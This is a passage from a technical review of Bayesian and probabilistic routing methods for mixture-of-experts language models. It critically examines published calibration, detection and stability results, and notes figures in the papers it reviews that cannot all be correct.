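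They then kept the top five experts and drew the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32, which allows 2,925 combinations in every layer. On competition problems that the model already solved reliably, its success rate fell by 0.1 per cent. Of 13 problems that it had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts, the model solved four within 32 attempts when experts were selected at random, and one when the choice of words was made more random instead. Frequent flips near the cutoff therefore did almost no harm on easy problems and occasionally led to a different solution on hard ones.

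Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, studied individual tokens in correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the selected experts in the last MoE layer with each of 32 alternative sets in turn. The sets were the same size as the original and were drawn at random with a preference for high-scoring experts. For each set, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. They then grouped the tokens by the average of these probabilities.

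| | Confident (above 0.9) | Ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) | Fragile (0.5 or below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the usual experts | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Usual set was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The choice among these sets made no practical difference for nearly four in five tokens. It mattered a great deal for the fragile ones, where the usual choice was the best less often than the 3 per cent expected by chance. The pattern was similar in three other models, with a gap of 12 to 25 percentage points on fragile tokens.

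Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens. They attribute this to training, which computes the loss only for the experts that ran. But their gap probably overstates the room for improvement, because they pick the best set after the next token is known. If the 33 sets gave probabilities scattered around 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best set would be about 20 points above the average even if there were no way to predict which one it would be. They acknowledge the related problem that some of the tokens in these correct solutions may have been lucky choices.

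They also retrained the last router to prefer the better sets, leaving the rest of the model frozen. The model then solved slightly more competition problems in repeated attempts, so part of the gap reflects choices that a linear router could have learned to make. But the gap on fragile tokens hardly changed, going from 19 points before the update to 20 to 22 after it.

Gu's experiments support the same conclusion. In DeepSeek-MoE, changed selections raised the loss by 0.204 on some tokens and lowered it by 0.182 on others, in the same averaged units, so about nine tenths of the effect cancelled out. In OLMoE, the margin predicted fairly well whether a flip would happen (AUROC 0.772). But neither the margin (0.490) nor a combination of 80 router statistics from all 16 layers (0.512) was much better than chance at predicting whether a flip would do harm.

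This limits what one can do about flips. Tran Huu and colleagues propose smoothing the output near routing boundaries, which makes the jumps smaller. When Gu tried this on the compressed model, the 0.043 gain on tokens with harmful flips roughly offset the 0.047 loss on tokens with helpful ones. Gu's study was small, and on 500 science questions the flips caused no measurable drop in accuracy. The study also tested only statistics of the router's scores as predictors of harmful flips, so a predictor that uses the token vector might still identify them.

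## Placing uncertainty on the logits or on the selection

Li and Wicker argue that it is "more effective to directly model the proximal effect", meaning the routing decision, than its cause in the weights. They built two such routers, one with a distribution over the logits and one with a random selection of experts. Both keep the pre-trained router weights fixed and add a small network that takes each token as input and sets the amount of randomness.

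### A learned Gaussian over the logits

The logit-space router, which Li and Wicker call the Variational Gaussian Logit Router, has four steps.

1. The frozen router computes its usual logits, l₀ = uW.
2. The added network reads the same token and outputs a shift Δ(u), with one number per expert, and a lower-triangular matrix L(u).
3. The router draws a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers and forms l = l₀ + Δ(u) + L(u)ε.
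4. During training, it selects the experts from a single draw. In use, it averages the softmax probabilities of 35 draws and then selects the top K.

For a given token, the logits are Gaussian with mean l₀ + Δ and covariance Σ = LLᵀ. The diagonal version gives each expert its own standard deviation σᵢ and assumes independent noise. The full-covariance version uses all the entries of L, 820 for 40 experts, so the logits of similar experts can rise and fall together. These correlations can differ from token to token, whereas the common weight-space approximation uses one fixed matrix for the experts across all tokens.

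This is amortised variational inference: one network learns to output the distribution for any token, so nobody has to fit a separate distribution to each. Training minimises

task loss + β · KL(N(l₀ + Δ, Σ) ‖ N(l₀, I))

The prior N(l₀, I) is centred on the original logits and has a standard deviation of 1 for each expert. The divergence works out as

½ (tr Σ + ‖Δ‖² − N − log det Σ)

or, in the diagonal version, ½ Σᵢ (σᵢ² + Δᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²). It is zero when there is no shift and every σᵢ is 1. Shrinking one σᵢ to 0.1 adds 1.8, so shrinking all 40 adds 72, before multiplication by β.

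The task loss pulls the other way. For any token, the average loss over random logits is at least as high as the loss at the best fixed logits, so a network that could set the mean freely would gain nothing from noise. Only the divergence keeps the spread open. Suppose noise with variance σ² in one logit raises the expected task loss by ½hσ², where h is the curvature of the loss. Minimising ½hσ² + ½β(σ² − log σ²) gives

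σ² = β/(β + h) = 1/(1 + h/β)

A Gaussian posterior that starts from a unit-variance prior has variance 1/(1 + kh) after k observations of the same quantity, so choosing β amounts to assuming a number of observations. Setting β = 0.01 gives every token the spread that would be right after 100 observations, and β = 0.1 gives the spread for 10. Li and Wicker chose β by a search on Granite, where it was typically 0.01 or 0.1, and used the same settings for the other models.

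The width also affects how repeatable the selection is, because an average over 35 draws is still noisy. In the X-MoE router, the logits of the top two experts differ by 0.07 on average. With independent noise at the prior's width of 1, the averaged probabilities would put two experts with that gap in the wrong order roughly 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent at a width of 0.1.

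Li objects that weight-space methods use many uncertain weights to describe a few logits. However, the full-covariance network has about 920,000 weights in each Granite layer, 15 times as many as the router, although they are fixed after training. The network's shift Δ also retrains the routing, so some of any improvement may come from better average logits rather than from modelling uncertainty.

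### A learned temperature for the selection

Li and Wicker's other router avoids the 35 draws. Its added network outputs one positive number per token, the temperature T(u). The router computes p = softmax(l₀/T(u)) and then samples K experts one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to p. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring experts nearly certain to run, and a high one makes all experts about equally likely to run.

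The toy router from the background section had logits of 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.5 and selected two experts. Top-K always picks experts 1 and 2. The table shows how often random selection picks each pair.

| Experts | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 36.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 12.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 and 4 | 6.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 2.3% | under 0.1% |
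| 3 and 4 | 2.1% | under 0.1% |

A single temperature per token can flatten or sharpen the probabilities, but it can't reorder the experts or indicate that expert 2's score is reliable while expert 3's is doubtful.

The intended prior is a uniform distribution over the experts. The divergence of p from it is log N minus the entropy of p, so the prior rewards evenly spread probabilities. Li and Wicker found entropy gradients potentially unstable and used a simpler penalty:

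task loss − β log T

With 40 experts, the divergence penalty can never exceed log 40, or about 3.7, while its substitute, −log T, grows without limit as T approaches zero. In principle, the substitute is therefore the stronger guard against the router becoming deterministic again.

Random selection blocks ordinary gradient training, as the random masks did for Concrete dropout. The usual remedy is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which is closely related to the method used there. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each l₀/T and taking the K highest results gives exactly the same distribution as K successive draws without replacement. During training, a softmax of the noisy scores replaces the hard ranking because the softmax has a gradient.

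Li and Wicker's pseudocode and printed code add the noise at different points. The code divides the logits by T and then adds the noise. The pseudocode adds the noise first and then divides the sum by T. Dividing the sum cannot change the ranking, so in the pseudocode T controls only how soft the approximation is. For two experts with logits 2 and 1, the expert with the higher logit ranks first in 99.995 per cent of draws with the code's order at T = 0.1, and in 73 per cent with the pseudocode's order at any T.

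The printed code is also faulty because it takes the K highest entries of a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With K = 8 and 40 experts, seven of the eight selections come from a 39-way tie at zero. The listing is abridged, so the experiments may have used different code, but a fault like this would make it hard to learn a useful temperature.

Li reports that the temperature often collapsed towards zero despite the penalty, and Li and Wicker name this as a remaining weakness of the method unless the network is initialised carefully. The collapse is unsurprising, because random selection sometimes runs experts that the pre-trained router ranks lower, which usually raises the task loss. If the loss rises in proportion to T, as cT, the temperature that minimises the total loss is β/c. Lowering T from 1 to 0.01 adds only 4.6β to the penalty, or 0.23 at β = 0.05. Li also takes the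 temperature's failure to rise on unfamiliar questions as a sign that the task loss had outweighed the penalty.

*Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) also uses a network to adjust the sharpness of routing for each token, but with a hard constraint instead of a penalty. The network outputs one multiplier per expert, and the multipliers must average 1, so it cannot sharpen every expert's score at once. It can still give nearly all the weight to one expert's multiplier, so the constraint prevents a uniform collapse but not every confident one.

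### Random routing as a training aid

Learned noise on router logits is older than any attempt to read it as uncertainty. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced noisy top-k gating together with the modern sparse MoE layer. Each expert's score is

lᵢ = (uW)ᵢ + ζᵢ · softplus((uW_noise)ᵢ)

where ζᵢ is a standard normal number, W_noise is a second trained matrix, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) keeps the noise scale positive. The router then keeps the K highest scores. This is almost the diagonal logit-space router, with a linear map in place of the hidden layer and without the shift or the prior.

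The purpose was to share work among the experts. Routers tend to favour a few experts, which then train faster and attract still more tokens. A penalty on uneven loads would help, but the number of tokens an expert receives is a whole number and has no gradient. With noise, each expert has a smooth probability of selection:

Φ(((uW)ᵢ − cutoff) / noise scale)

An expert is selected if its noisy score exceeds a cutoff, the K-th highest noisy score among the other experts. Summing each expert's selection probability over a batch gives its expected load, which gradient training can adjust. An expert whose score before noise is 0.5 below the cutoff has a 24 per cent chance of selection at the initial noise scale of 0.69 and practically none at 0.1.

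A wider spread can therefore even out the loads, and the load penalty may reward it for that reason alone. In one test, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load without any balancing penalty and 1.15 times with the load penalty. The load penalty also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 39.8 to 35.7. A penalty on the experts' total gate weights, which doesn't need the noise, gave nearly the same perplexity but a less even load.

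More recently, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, put a distribution directly on sets of experts. The probability of a set S with exactly K members is

Pr(S) = exp(Σ_{i∈S} lᵢ) / Z

where Z adds up the numerator over all such sets. In the toy router, experts 1 and 2 run together with probability 0.38, and experts 1 and 3 with probability 0.34. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing, as with an ordinary router.

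Li and Wicker dismiss a distribution over the selection itself as "combinatorially intractable". For this family it is not. One can add the experts one at a time while keeping a running total for each set size:

Z(n, k) = Z(n − 1, k) + exp(lₙ) · Z(n − 1, k − 1)

The first term covers sets without expert n, and the second covers sets with it. Choosing 8 experts from 40 takes about 320 of these updates, although there are nearly 77 million possible sets. The same calculation gives each expert's marginal, which is its probability of being selected. In the toy router, the marginals are 0.79, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.13.

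Zhao and colleagues use the distribution to train the router. Ordinary training treats the selected set as fixed when it computes gradients, so the router learns how to weight the chosen experts but gets no direct signal about whether to choose others. *ProbMoE* runs a randomly drawn set and computes gradients as though each expert's 0 or 1 in the mask were its marginal probability of being selected. Each marginal depends on all the logits, so the scores of unselected experts also receive a signal. At inference, the router deterministically takes the most probable set, which is the Top-K set.

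This raised OLMoE's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 45.9 per cent with conventional training to 50.2 per cent. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it made no difference to the mathematics score but raised the translation score from 30.0 to 39.2. In a separate test on OLMoE, random selection with a different gradient estimate reached only 46.6 per cent on the mathematics problems, so random exploration alone does not account for the gain.

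A variant lets the number of experts vary within limits. The most probable set then contains every expert with a positive logit, up to the maximum, and tends to be larger for rarer tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe this as adapting to routing uncertainty. But a token with eight strongly positive logits would get eight experts even if there were no doubt about any of them.

| Method | What is random | Purpose |
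|---|---|---|
| Logit-space router | Logits, in training and use | Measure uncertainty and improve calibration |
| Temperature router | Selection, in training and use | Measure uncertainty and improve calibration without repeated draws |
| Noisy top-k gating | Logits, in training | Balance the load |
| *ProbMoE* | Selection, in training | Give the router better gradients and more exploration |

The gradient problem that Zhao and colleagues address also affects the logit-space router. Li and Wicker's algorithm sends each sampled logit vector through an ordinary Top-K step and doesn't correct for that step's missing gradient. The network that sets the noise therefore learns how noise changes the weights of the selected experts, but not directly how often it causes a harmful change in which experts are selected.

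### Modelling the cause and modelling the effect

A learned logit distribution has a clear advantage over a linear router with uncertain weights because its spread can rise between two groups of familiar tokens. Suppose the familiar tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the added network has two hidden units, ReLU(u₁ − u₂) and ReLU(u₂ − u₁). If log σ is −2.3 times their sum, σ is 0.1 at both familiar tokens and 1 halfway between them. A linear router with the same σ at the familiar tokens could reach at most 0.1 at the midpoint, or 0.14 after normalising the midpoint's length, whatever the distribution over its weights. The logit-space prior is also already in logit units, so it doesn't need rescaling for the size of the token vector.

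The same flexibility leaves the spread unconstrained away from the training data. For example, suppose each token has a third coordinate that is always zero in training. The unfamiliar token (0, 0, 1) gets σ = 1 if the hidden units ignore that coordinate, but σ = 0.1 if the first unit happens to give it a weight of 1. Both networks have the same training loss. Li and Wicker initialise the full-covariance network with every σ close to 1, which favours a wide spread on unfamiliar tokens, but hidden units that also respond to the new direction can narrow it. In their tests, the learned variance tended to be higher on medical and legal questions than on familiar science questions, though their objective doesn't guarantee this.

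The spread also does not respond properly to the amount of data. In the earlier regression example, the exact posterior's standard deviations were 0.03 in a common direction, 0.30 in a rare one and 1 in an unseen one. A logit distribution trained perfectly on the same data with β = 0.01 would give 0.10 in both the common and rare directions, and could give anything in the unseen one. Copying every training example a thousand times would leave its objective unchanged, which is the fault Osband and colleagues found in dropout.

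The logit-space router gives each token's logits their own prior, without the link between tokens that shared router weights provide. Li's thesis acknowledges that weight-space methods "capture true epistemic uncertainty". The logit-space router places uncertainty directly on the logits and so leaves out some information, including how much data supports each decision.

The spread instead measures how little the logits matter to the loss. By the formula above, σ approaches 1 as h approaches zero. This happens when two experts compute the same thing, or when each expert is right for half the tokens with a given vector, even if a million examples have established those odds. Yoon and colleagues found that changing the experts in the last layer made no practical difference for nearly four in five tokens. A wide spread does the least harm on those tokens, so a high variance may mean that the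 choice is unimportant, that it is ambiguous, or that the model lacks data for it.

Computer vision researchers had used learned logit noise to represent ambiguity in the data rather than uncertainty about the weights. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal add Gaussian noise to a classifier's logits, with a standard deviation learned from the input. They average the probabilities over the noise before computing the loss, so noise can reduce the loss from bad labels. For a two-class model with a logit of 4, the loss on a wrong label is 4.0 without noise and about 1.7 with a standard deviation of 4. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021), which uses a learned variance when estimating distances in photographs, notes that more training data cannot reduce this kind of uncertainty.

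These researchers also put a distribution on the weights to measure the model's ignorance. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) reports that adding Monte Carlo dropout to the learned noise improved image labelling and depth estimation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests a version that runs the network with 30 dropout masks and averages over the logit noise separately for each mask. Disagreement among the 30 averages reflects uncertainty about the weights, while the learned noise represents ambiguity in the data. A router could do the same with several separately trained copies of the added network, but this would bring back weight samples.

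Drawing separate noise for each token also stops similar tokens from getting similar noise, as it did when logits were drawn directly from weight noise. The temperature router draws independently for each token, so if two experts are tied for the last available slot, identical tokens get different experts half the time. The logit-space router reduces this problem by averaging 35 draws. Reusing one noise vector ε for a whole text would remove it for identical tokens, but unrelated tokens would also share that noise, whereas under independent weight noise the logits of perpendicular tokens are uncorrelated.

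## Experiments on mixture-of-experts routers

Two works compare weight-space and logit-space uncertainty on the routers of real language models. Li's thesis tests six kinds of router, including an ensemble, on one model, Granite. The later paper by Li and Wicker leaves out the ensemble and adds two larger models. If representing uncertainty through the weights does harm in practice, the harm should appear in these experiments.

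### Models, tasks and training

| | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3.3B | 14.3B | 16.4B |
| Parameters active per token | 0.8B | 2.7B | 2.8B |
| MoE layers | 32 | 24 | 27 |
| Experts selected | 8 of 40 | 4 of 60 | 6 of 64 |

All the tests use multiple-choice questions, so the probability of the chosen letter serves as the model's confidence. The four tasks are OpenBookQA (elementary science), ARC-Challenge (harder school science), SciQ (broader science) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), each with 500 test questions.

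The first stage of training fine-tuned the model with its ordinary routers. In the second, each new kind of router started from that model and trained further with its own objective, in the ten layers whose selections had been most sensitive to input noise. In the paper, this second stage lasted up to ten passes through the data, with early stopping based on the NLL on 50 held-out questions. The dropout rate was 0.05, and every method that needs repeated draws used 35 of them. The thesis's ensemble had ten routers, all fine-tuned from the same weights, which limits their diversity (see the section on deep ensembles).

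Li and Wicker tuned their settings only on Granite and reused them on the other two models. Their Granite calibration figures are the same as those in the thesis. The paper calls these figures averages over five runs, but according to Li they are averages over five random evaluations. Their small standard deviations are therefore weak evidence of how much a newly trained router's results would differ. The test sets also add noise, since an accuracy of 75 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

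### Calibration on Granite

The table gives the ECE for each router. The fixed-temperature router selects experts at random, using one temperature for all tokens.

| Router | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.183 |
| Fixed temperature | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Dropout | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| SWAG | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.096 |
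| Ensemble of ten | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Logit-space, diagonal | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Logit-space, full covariance | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Learned temperature | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

The ordinary model's calibration was very easy to beat. On OpenBookQA it answered 74.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and an ECE of 0.252 at that accuracy means it was almost completely certain of nearly every answer. Its NLL was 1.38, about the same as if it had given each of the four options a probability of 25 per cent.

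Weight noise removed most of this error. Dropout achieved between 83 and 92 per cent of the full-covariance router's improvement across the four tasks, including 91 per cent on OpenBookQA. SWAG did about as well except on MedMCQA, where it achieved 54 per cent.

The remaining differences are hard to interpret because ECE is noisy on a test set this small. In a group of 50 questions with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, the observed accuracy will be off by about 5 percentage points on average. With ten groups and widely spread confidences, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of 0.03 or 0.04. The gap between 0.037 and 0.015 could therefore be largely due to chance.

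The methods are nearly tied on NLL, which doesn't depend on grouping the answers. On OpenBookQA, dropout scored 0.650, while SWAG and the full-covariance logit-space router both scored 0.652. The three were within 0.01 of each other on SciQ and within 0.03 on MedMCQA. The logit-space router had a visible lead only on ARC-Challenge, where it scored 0.122 against 0.146 for dropout and 0.138 for SWAG.

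### Calibration on Qwen and DeepSeek

Weight-space methods did much worse on the two larger models. The table again gives ECE.

| Model and task | Ordinary | Fixed temperature | Dropout | SWAG | Full-covariance logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OpenBookQA | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 0.252 | 0.102 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.022 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 0.274 | 0.111 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.023 |
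| Qwen, MedMCQA | 0.190 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek, OpenBookQA | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.103 | 0.140 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 0.237 | 0.188 | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.146 |
| DeepSeek, SciQ | 0.279 | 0.121 | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek, MedMCQA | 0.212 | 0.124 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.038 |

Dropout achieved between 23 and 67 per cent of the full-covariance router's improvement here. In five of the eight rows, both weight-space methods were worse than random selection at a fixed temperature, which learns nothing about individual tokens. These results are the strongest support for Li and Wicker's argument, and sampling noise cannot explain gaps as large as 0.198 against 0.022.

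Dropout came closer to the logit-space router on NLL than on ECE. On Qwen and ARC-Challenge, NLL fell from 1.852 to 1.134 with dropout and to 0.892 with full-covariance logits. Dropout thus achieved three quarters of the full-covariance method's improvement in NLL, but less than a quarter of its improvement in ECE. On DeepSeek and SciQ, the two methods had almost the same NLL (0.296 and 0.292) despite very different ECEs. The logit-space router still had clearly lower NLL on three of Qwen's four tasks and two of DeepSeek's.

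The results may have changed between models because the settings came from Granite. SWAG's spread depends on the learning rate, batch size and length of the run, and a dropout rate of 0.05 won't necessarily suit every router. The logit-space methods also kept their Granite settings but transferred better, which is a practical advantage even if a separate search would have helped dropout and SWAG.

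### Accuracy and the missing controls

Li and Wicker's methods lowered accuracy on the medical questions, contrary to their claim that the methods reduce calibration error without lowering accuracy. The claim is roughly true on the science questions. On MedMCQA, Granite's accuracy was 0.550 with ordinary routers and between 0.476 and 0.494 with every Bayesian router, which is 28 to 37 fewer correct answers out of 500. With the best Bayesian router, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points on Qwen and 2 percentage points on DeepSeek.

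The drops on Granite are very similar across methods. The ensemble, which adds no noise in use, fell to 0.484, and the fixed-temperature router fell to 0.486. On SciQ, all the alternatives rose instead, from 0.850 to between 0.874 and 0.884. The alternatives resemble each other much more than any of them resembles the ordinary router, so what they share seems to matter more than the kind of distribution they use.

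Extra training is one possible explanation for the improved calibration. The Bayesian routers trained for a second stage, which in the paper stopped when held-out NLL stopped improving. Neither work reports a fair control, which would give an ordinary router the same extra training and stopping rule without the noise. Extra training cannot explain all of the improvement, because the fixed-temperature router also improved calibration and its only setting is one number. But without the control, we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.252 to 0.037 comes from dropout noise.

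The same control would help with the logit-space routers. Li and Wicker attribute any gain "strictly" to probabilistic routing because the rest of the model is frozen, but the added networks also shift the average logits. A version that learned only the shift would test whether the shift explains the gain.

It is also unclear why noise in a router would correct the model's confidence so well. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles usually reduce overconfidence by averaging several answers. These routers average before selecting experts, so the model still produces a single answer. The benefit must therefore come from choosing different experts or weighting them more evenly, and an ordinary router could in principle learn to do either.

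Li also does not test temperature scaling of the model's final answers, despite calling it "a very strong baseline". Temperature scaling leaves every answer unchanged, so it could not have caused the losses on MedMCQA. The fixed-temperature router has a similar name but applies its temperature to the choice of experts.

### Which layers to change

Li began by making expert selection random in one layer at a time. This badly reduced accuracy in the first two layers, but in most middle and later layers, a temperature of 0.3 lowered the ECE and left accuracy about the same. Although the method was crude and used no posterior, this benefit motivated the more elaborate methods.

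The paper then compared four ways of choosing ten layers in Granite. The table gives the ECE on OpenBookQA, where the unchanged model scored 0.252.

| Layers changed | Dropout | Full-covariance logits | Learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 0.302 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| Middle ten | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| Last ten | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.145 |
| Ten most sensitive to noise | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.052 |

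The choice of layers mattered more than the choice of method. Dropout in the sensitive layers was far better than full-covariance logits in any other layers, and dropout in the first ten layers made calibration worse. In the thesis, changing only the last five layers gave an ECE of 0.113 with dropout and 0.103 with full-covariance logits, so changing ten late layers was no better than changing five.

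The sensitive groups that both works list contain twelve layers, or ten without the first two, spread through the whole network. Surprisingly, this scattered set did much better than any block of consecutive layers, and repeating the experiment on another model would be valuable. Li warns that other MoE models may not have such distinct sensitive layers.

### Figures that conflict

Some of the published numbers cannot all be right. On Granite and ARC-Challenge, the full-covariance router has an accuracy of 0.880, an ECE of 0.012 and an NLL of 0.122. Simple arithmetic gives a higher minimum for the NLL:

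1. When the model's top answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.693. With 12 per cent of answers wrong, this contributes at least 0.083.
2. The average confidence cannot differ from the accuracy by more than the ECE, so it is at most 0.892.
3. If the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.5, the right ones can average at most 0.945, which contributes at least 0.049. (Less confidence in the wrong answers would cost more than it saved.)

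The NLL must therefore be at least 0.133. The diagonal router's reported NLL of 0.125 is also below its minimum of 0.131. The accuracy, ECE and NLL can all be correct only if they came from different sets of predictions.

The ordinary model's ECE exceeds its error rate in five of the twelve combinations of model and task. On SciQ, for example, Granite has an error rate of 0.150 and an ECE of 0.223. Overconfidence alone cannot produce this gap, because even a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Either these models were badly underconfident on many questions, which contradicts Li and Wicker's account of them as overconfident, or the figures contain mistakes. At least one figure is certainly wrong, a maximum calibration error of 1.462, because that quantity cannot exceed 1.

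The thesis and the paper also describe the training differently, although their Granite results are identical. In the thesis, the first stage adapts the attention layers and then fine-tunes the routers. In the paper, it adapts the attention layers and the experts, and leaves the router weights as they were after pre-training.

The large improvements over the ordinary model appear in every combination and hold up despite these caveats. But because of the caveats, differences of a few hundredths between methods deserve little weight until someone reruns the experiments.

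### Recognising unfamiliar questions

The detection tests measured how well an uncertainty score separated OpenBookQA questions from those in four other datasets. The models were trained only on OpenBookQA. Li and Wicker took the router's score at the last token and averaged it over the ten modified layers. The thesis also tested the entropy of the model's final answer. The table gives the AUROC for Granite.

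| Router and score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gate entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Ordinary, answer entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| Dropout, logit variance | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Dropout, answer entropy | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.793 | 0.802 | 0.726 |
| Full covariance, logit variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
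| Full covariance, answer entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.756 |

The paper compares router scores only with each other, and in that comparison the gains look substantial. Dropout's logit variance raised the average from 0.652 to 0.717, and the full-covariance router raised it to 0.749. The corresponding averages were 0.677, 0.742 and 0.773 on Qwen, and 0.637, 0.700 and 0.733 on DeepSeek. On each of the three models, dropout achieved about two thirds of the full-covariance router's improvement.

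The ordinary model's answer entropy scored 0.711 on average with no change to the routers, practically the same as dropout's logit variance. For both the dropout and the full-covariance model, answer entropy also scored slightly better than the variance inside the router. The router's variance may still be useful when there is no short answer to measure, but these tests do not show that it contains information missing from the output.

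No score worked well on ARC-Easy, where every AUROC was close to 0.61. Like OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy covers elementary science, so its questions may be similar to those the model was trained on. With 500 questions on each side, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.016. The differences between scores are larger than that on medicine and law, but mostly smaller on ARC-Easy.

Dropout's logit variance does not need dropout, or even repeated draws. From the covariance formula for a shared mask, the total variance is

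p/(1 − p) · Σ_d u_d² Σᵢ W_di²

At a rate of 0.05, the first factor is 1/19 for every token, so it has no effect on the AUROC. The rest is a weighted squared length of the token vector, which a program could compute once for any router, including an ordinary one. Dropout's success at detection is therefore evidence that unfamiliar questions produce token vectors with larger values in the coordinates the router uses most, but it is weak evidence that the dropout distribution represents what the router failed to learn.

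The temperature router's results differ between the thesis and the paper. With gate entropy as the score, its AUROC on medical questions is 0.683 in the thesis and 0.834 in the paper. Its average over the four sets rises from 0.646, slightly below the ordinary router, to 0.743, nearly the best. The paper computes the entropy after dividing the logits by the learned temperature. The thesis may have used a different formula, which could explain the change. Li and Wicker suggest that the temperature and the logits are informative together. The temperature alone had an average AUROC of 0.509 in both works, close to guessing, so it is still unclear how it adds so much to the entropy.

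### Stability under input noise

The thesis reports Jaccard similarity at one level of input noise on Granite. The paper repeats the test on the other models with fewer methods.

| Router | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.712 |
| Fixed temperature | 0.722 | | |
| Dropout | 0.822 | 0.662 | 0.732 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.824 | | |
| Learned temperature | 0.840 | 0.668 | 0.746 |
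| Logit-space, diagonal | 0.853 | | |
| SWAG | 0.883 | | |
| Logit-space, full covariance | 0.897 | 0.672 | 0.758 |

On Granite, the ordinary router replaced roughly 1.7 of its eight experts under this noise. Dropout reduced that to about 0.8, SWAG to 0.5 and the full-covariance router, the best logit-space method, to 0.4. SWAG was also more stable than the diagonal logit-space method. Even if the weight-space methods gave routers unusually poor uncertainty estimates, they did not make expert selection fragile in this test.

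The 38 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract matches the rise from 0.650 to 0.897 on Granite. The same comparison gives improvements of 9 per cent on Qwen and 6 per cent on DeepSeek. At the lowest noise level on DeepSeek, the full-covariance router was slightly less stable than the ordinary one (0.948 against 0.956). The paper's tables also give two lower values for the full-covariance router on Granite, 0.886 in the stability results and an implied 0.866 in the comparison of layers.

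It isn't clear why uncertainty should make routing more stable. Averaging over small, symmetric weight noise leaves the ranking of the experts almost unchanged, so a SWAG router should select much the same experts as one that uses only its mean weights. It is just as hard to attribute the ensemble's gain to disagreement between its ten routers, since they all started from the same weights. Further training may instead have widened the margins between experts. Testing each method's average router without the noise would settle this.

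The temperature router's score is stranger, because this router draws its experts at random and two runs on the same token should differ even when the input doesn't change. At the lowest noise level on Granite, it still scored 0.962, meaning about 7.8 of the eight experts matched. Unless both runs used the same random numbers, the temperature must have been so low that the selection was nearly fixed. That would fit the collapse towards zero that Li describes, but it would make the large improvement in calibration harder to explain.

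### Memory and computation

The works agree on most of the memory and compute requirements, but not on how much memory MC dropout needs. The figures are for ten Granite layers and are percentages of the parameters or operations that the model uses for one token.

| Router | Memory, thesis | Memory, paper | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0 | 2.61% | 2.32% |
| SWAG | 2.61% | 2.61% | 2.32% |
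| Ensemble of ten | 0.69% | | 0.66% |
| Logit-space, diagonal | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.77% |
| Logit-space, full covariance | 1.15% | 1.15% | 1.07% |
| Learned temperature | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.67% |

Li counts no extra memory for dropout because the mask applies to the token vector and every pass uses the same weights. Li and Wicker calculate their figure assuming a separate copy of the weights for each pass. Li's count is correct for the method described in the thesis. A program can multiply 35 masked copies of the token by one weight matrix. For a single token, those copies contain 53,760 numbers per layer, while the duplicated weights would contain about 2.1 million.

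The abstract's claim of less than 1 per cent extra computation is true for the diagonal and temperature routers. The full-covariance router, which has the best calibration, adds slightly more than 1 per cent. All these overheads are small, and they are counts of operations rather than measurements of running time.

### Evidence on weight covariance

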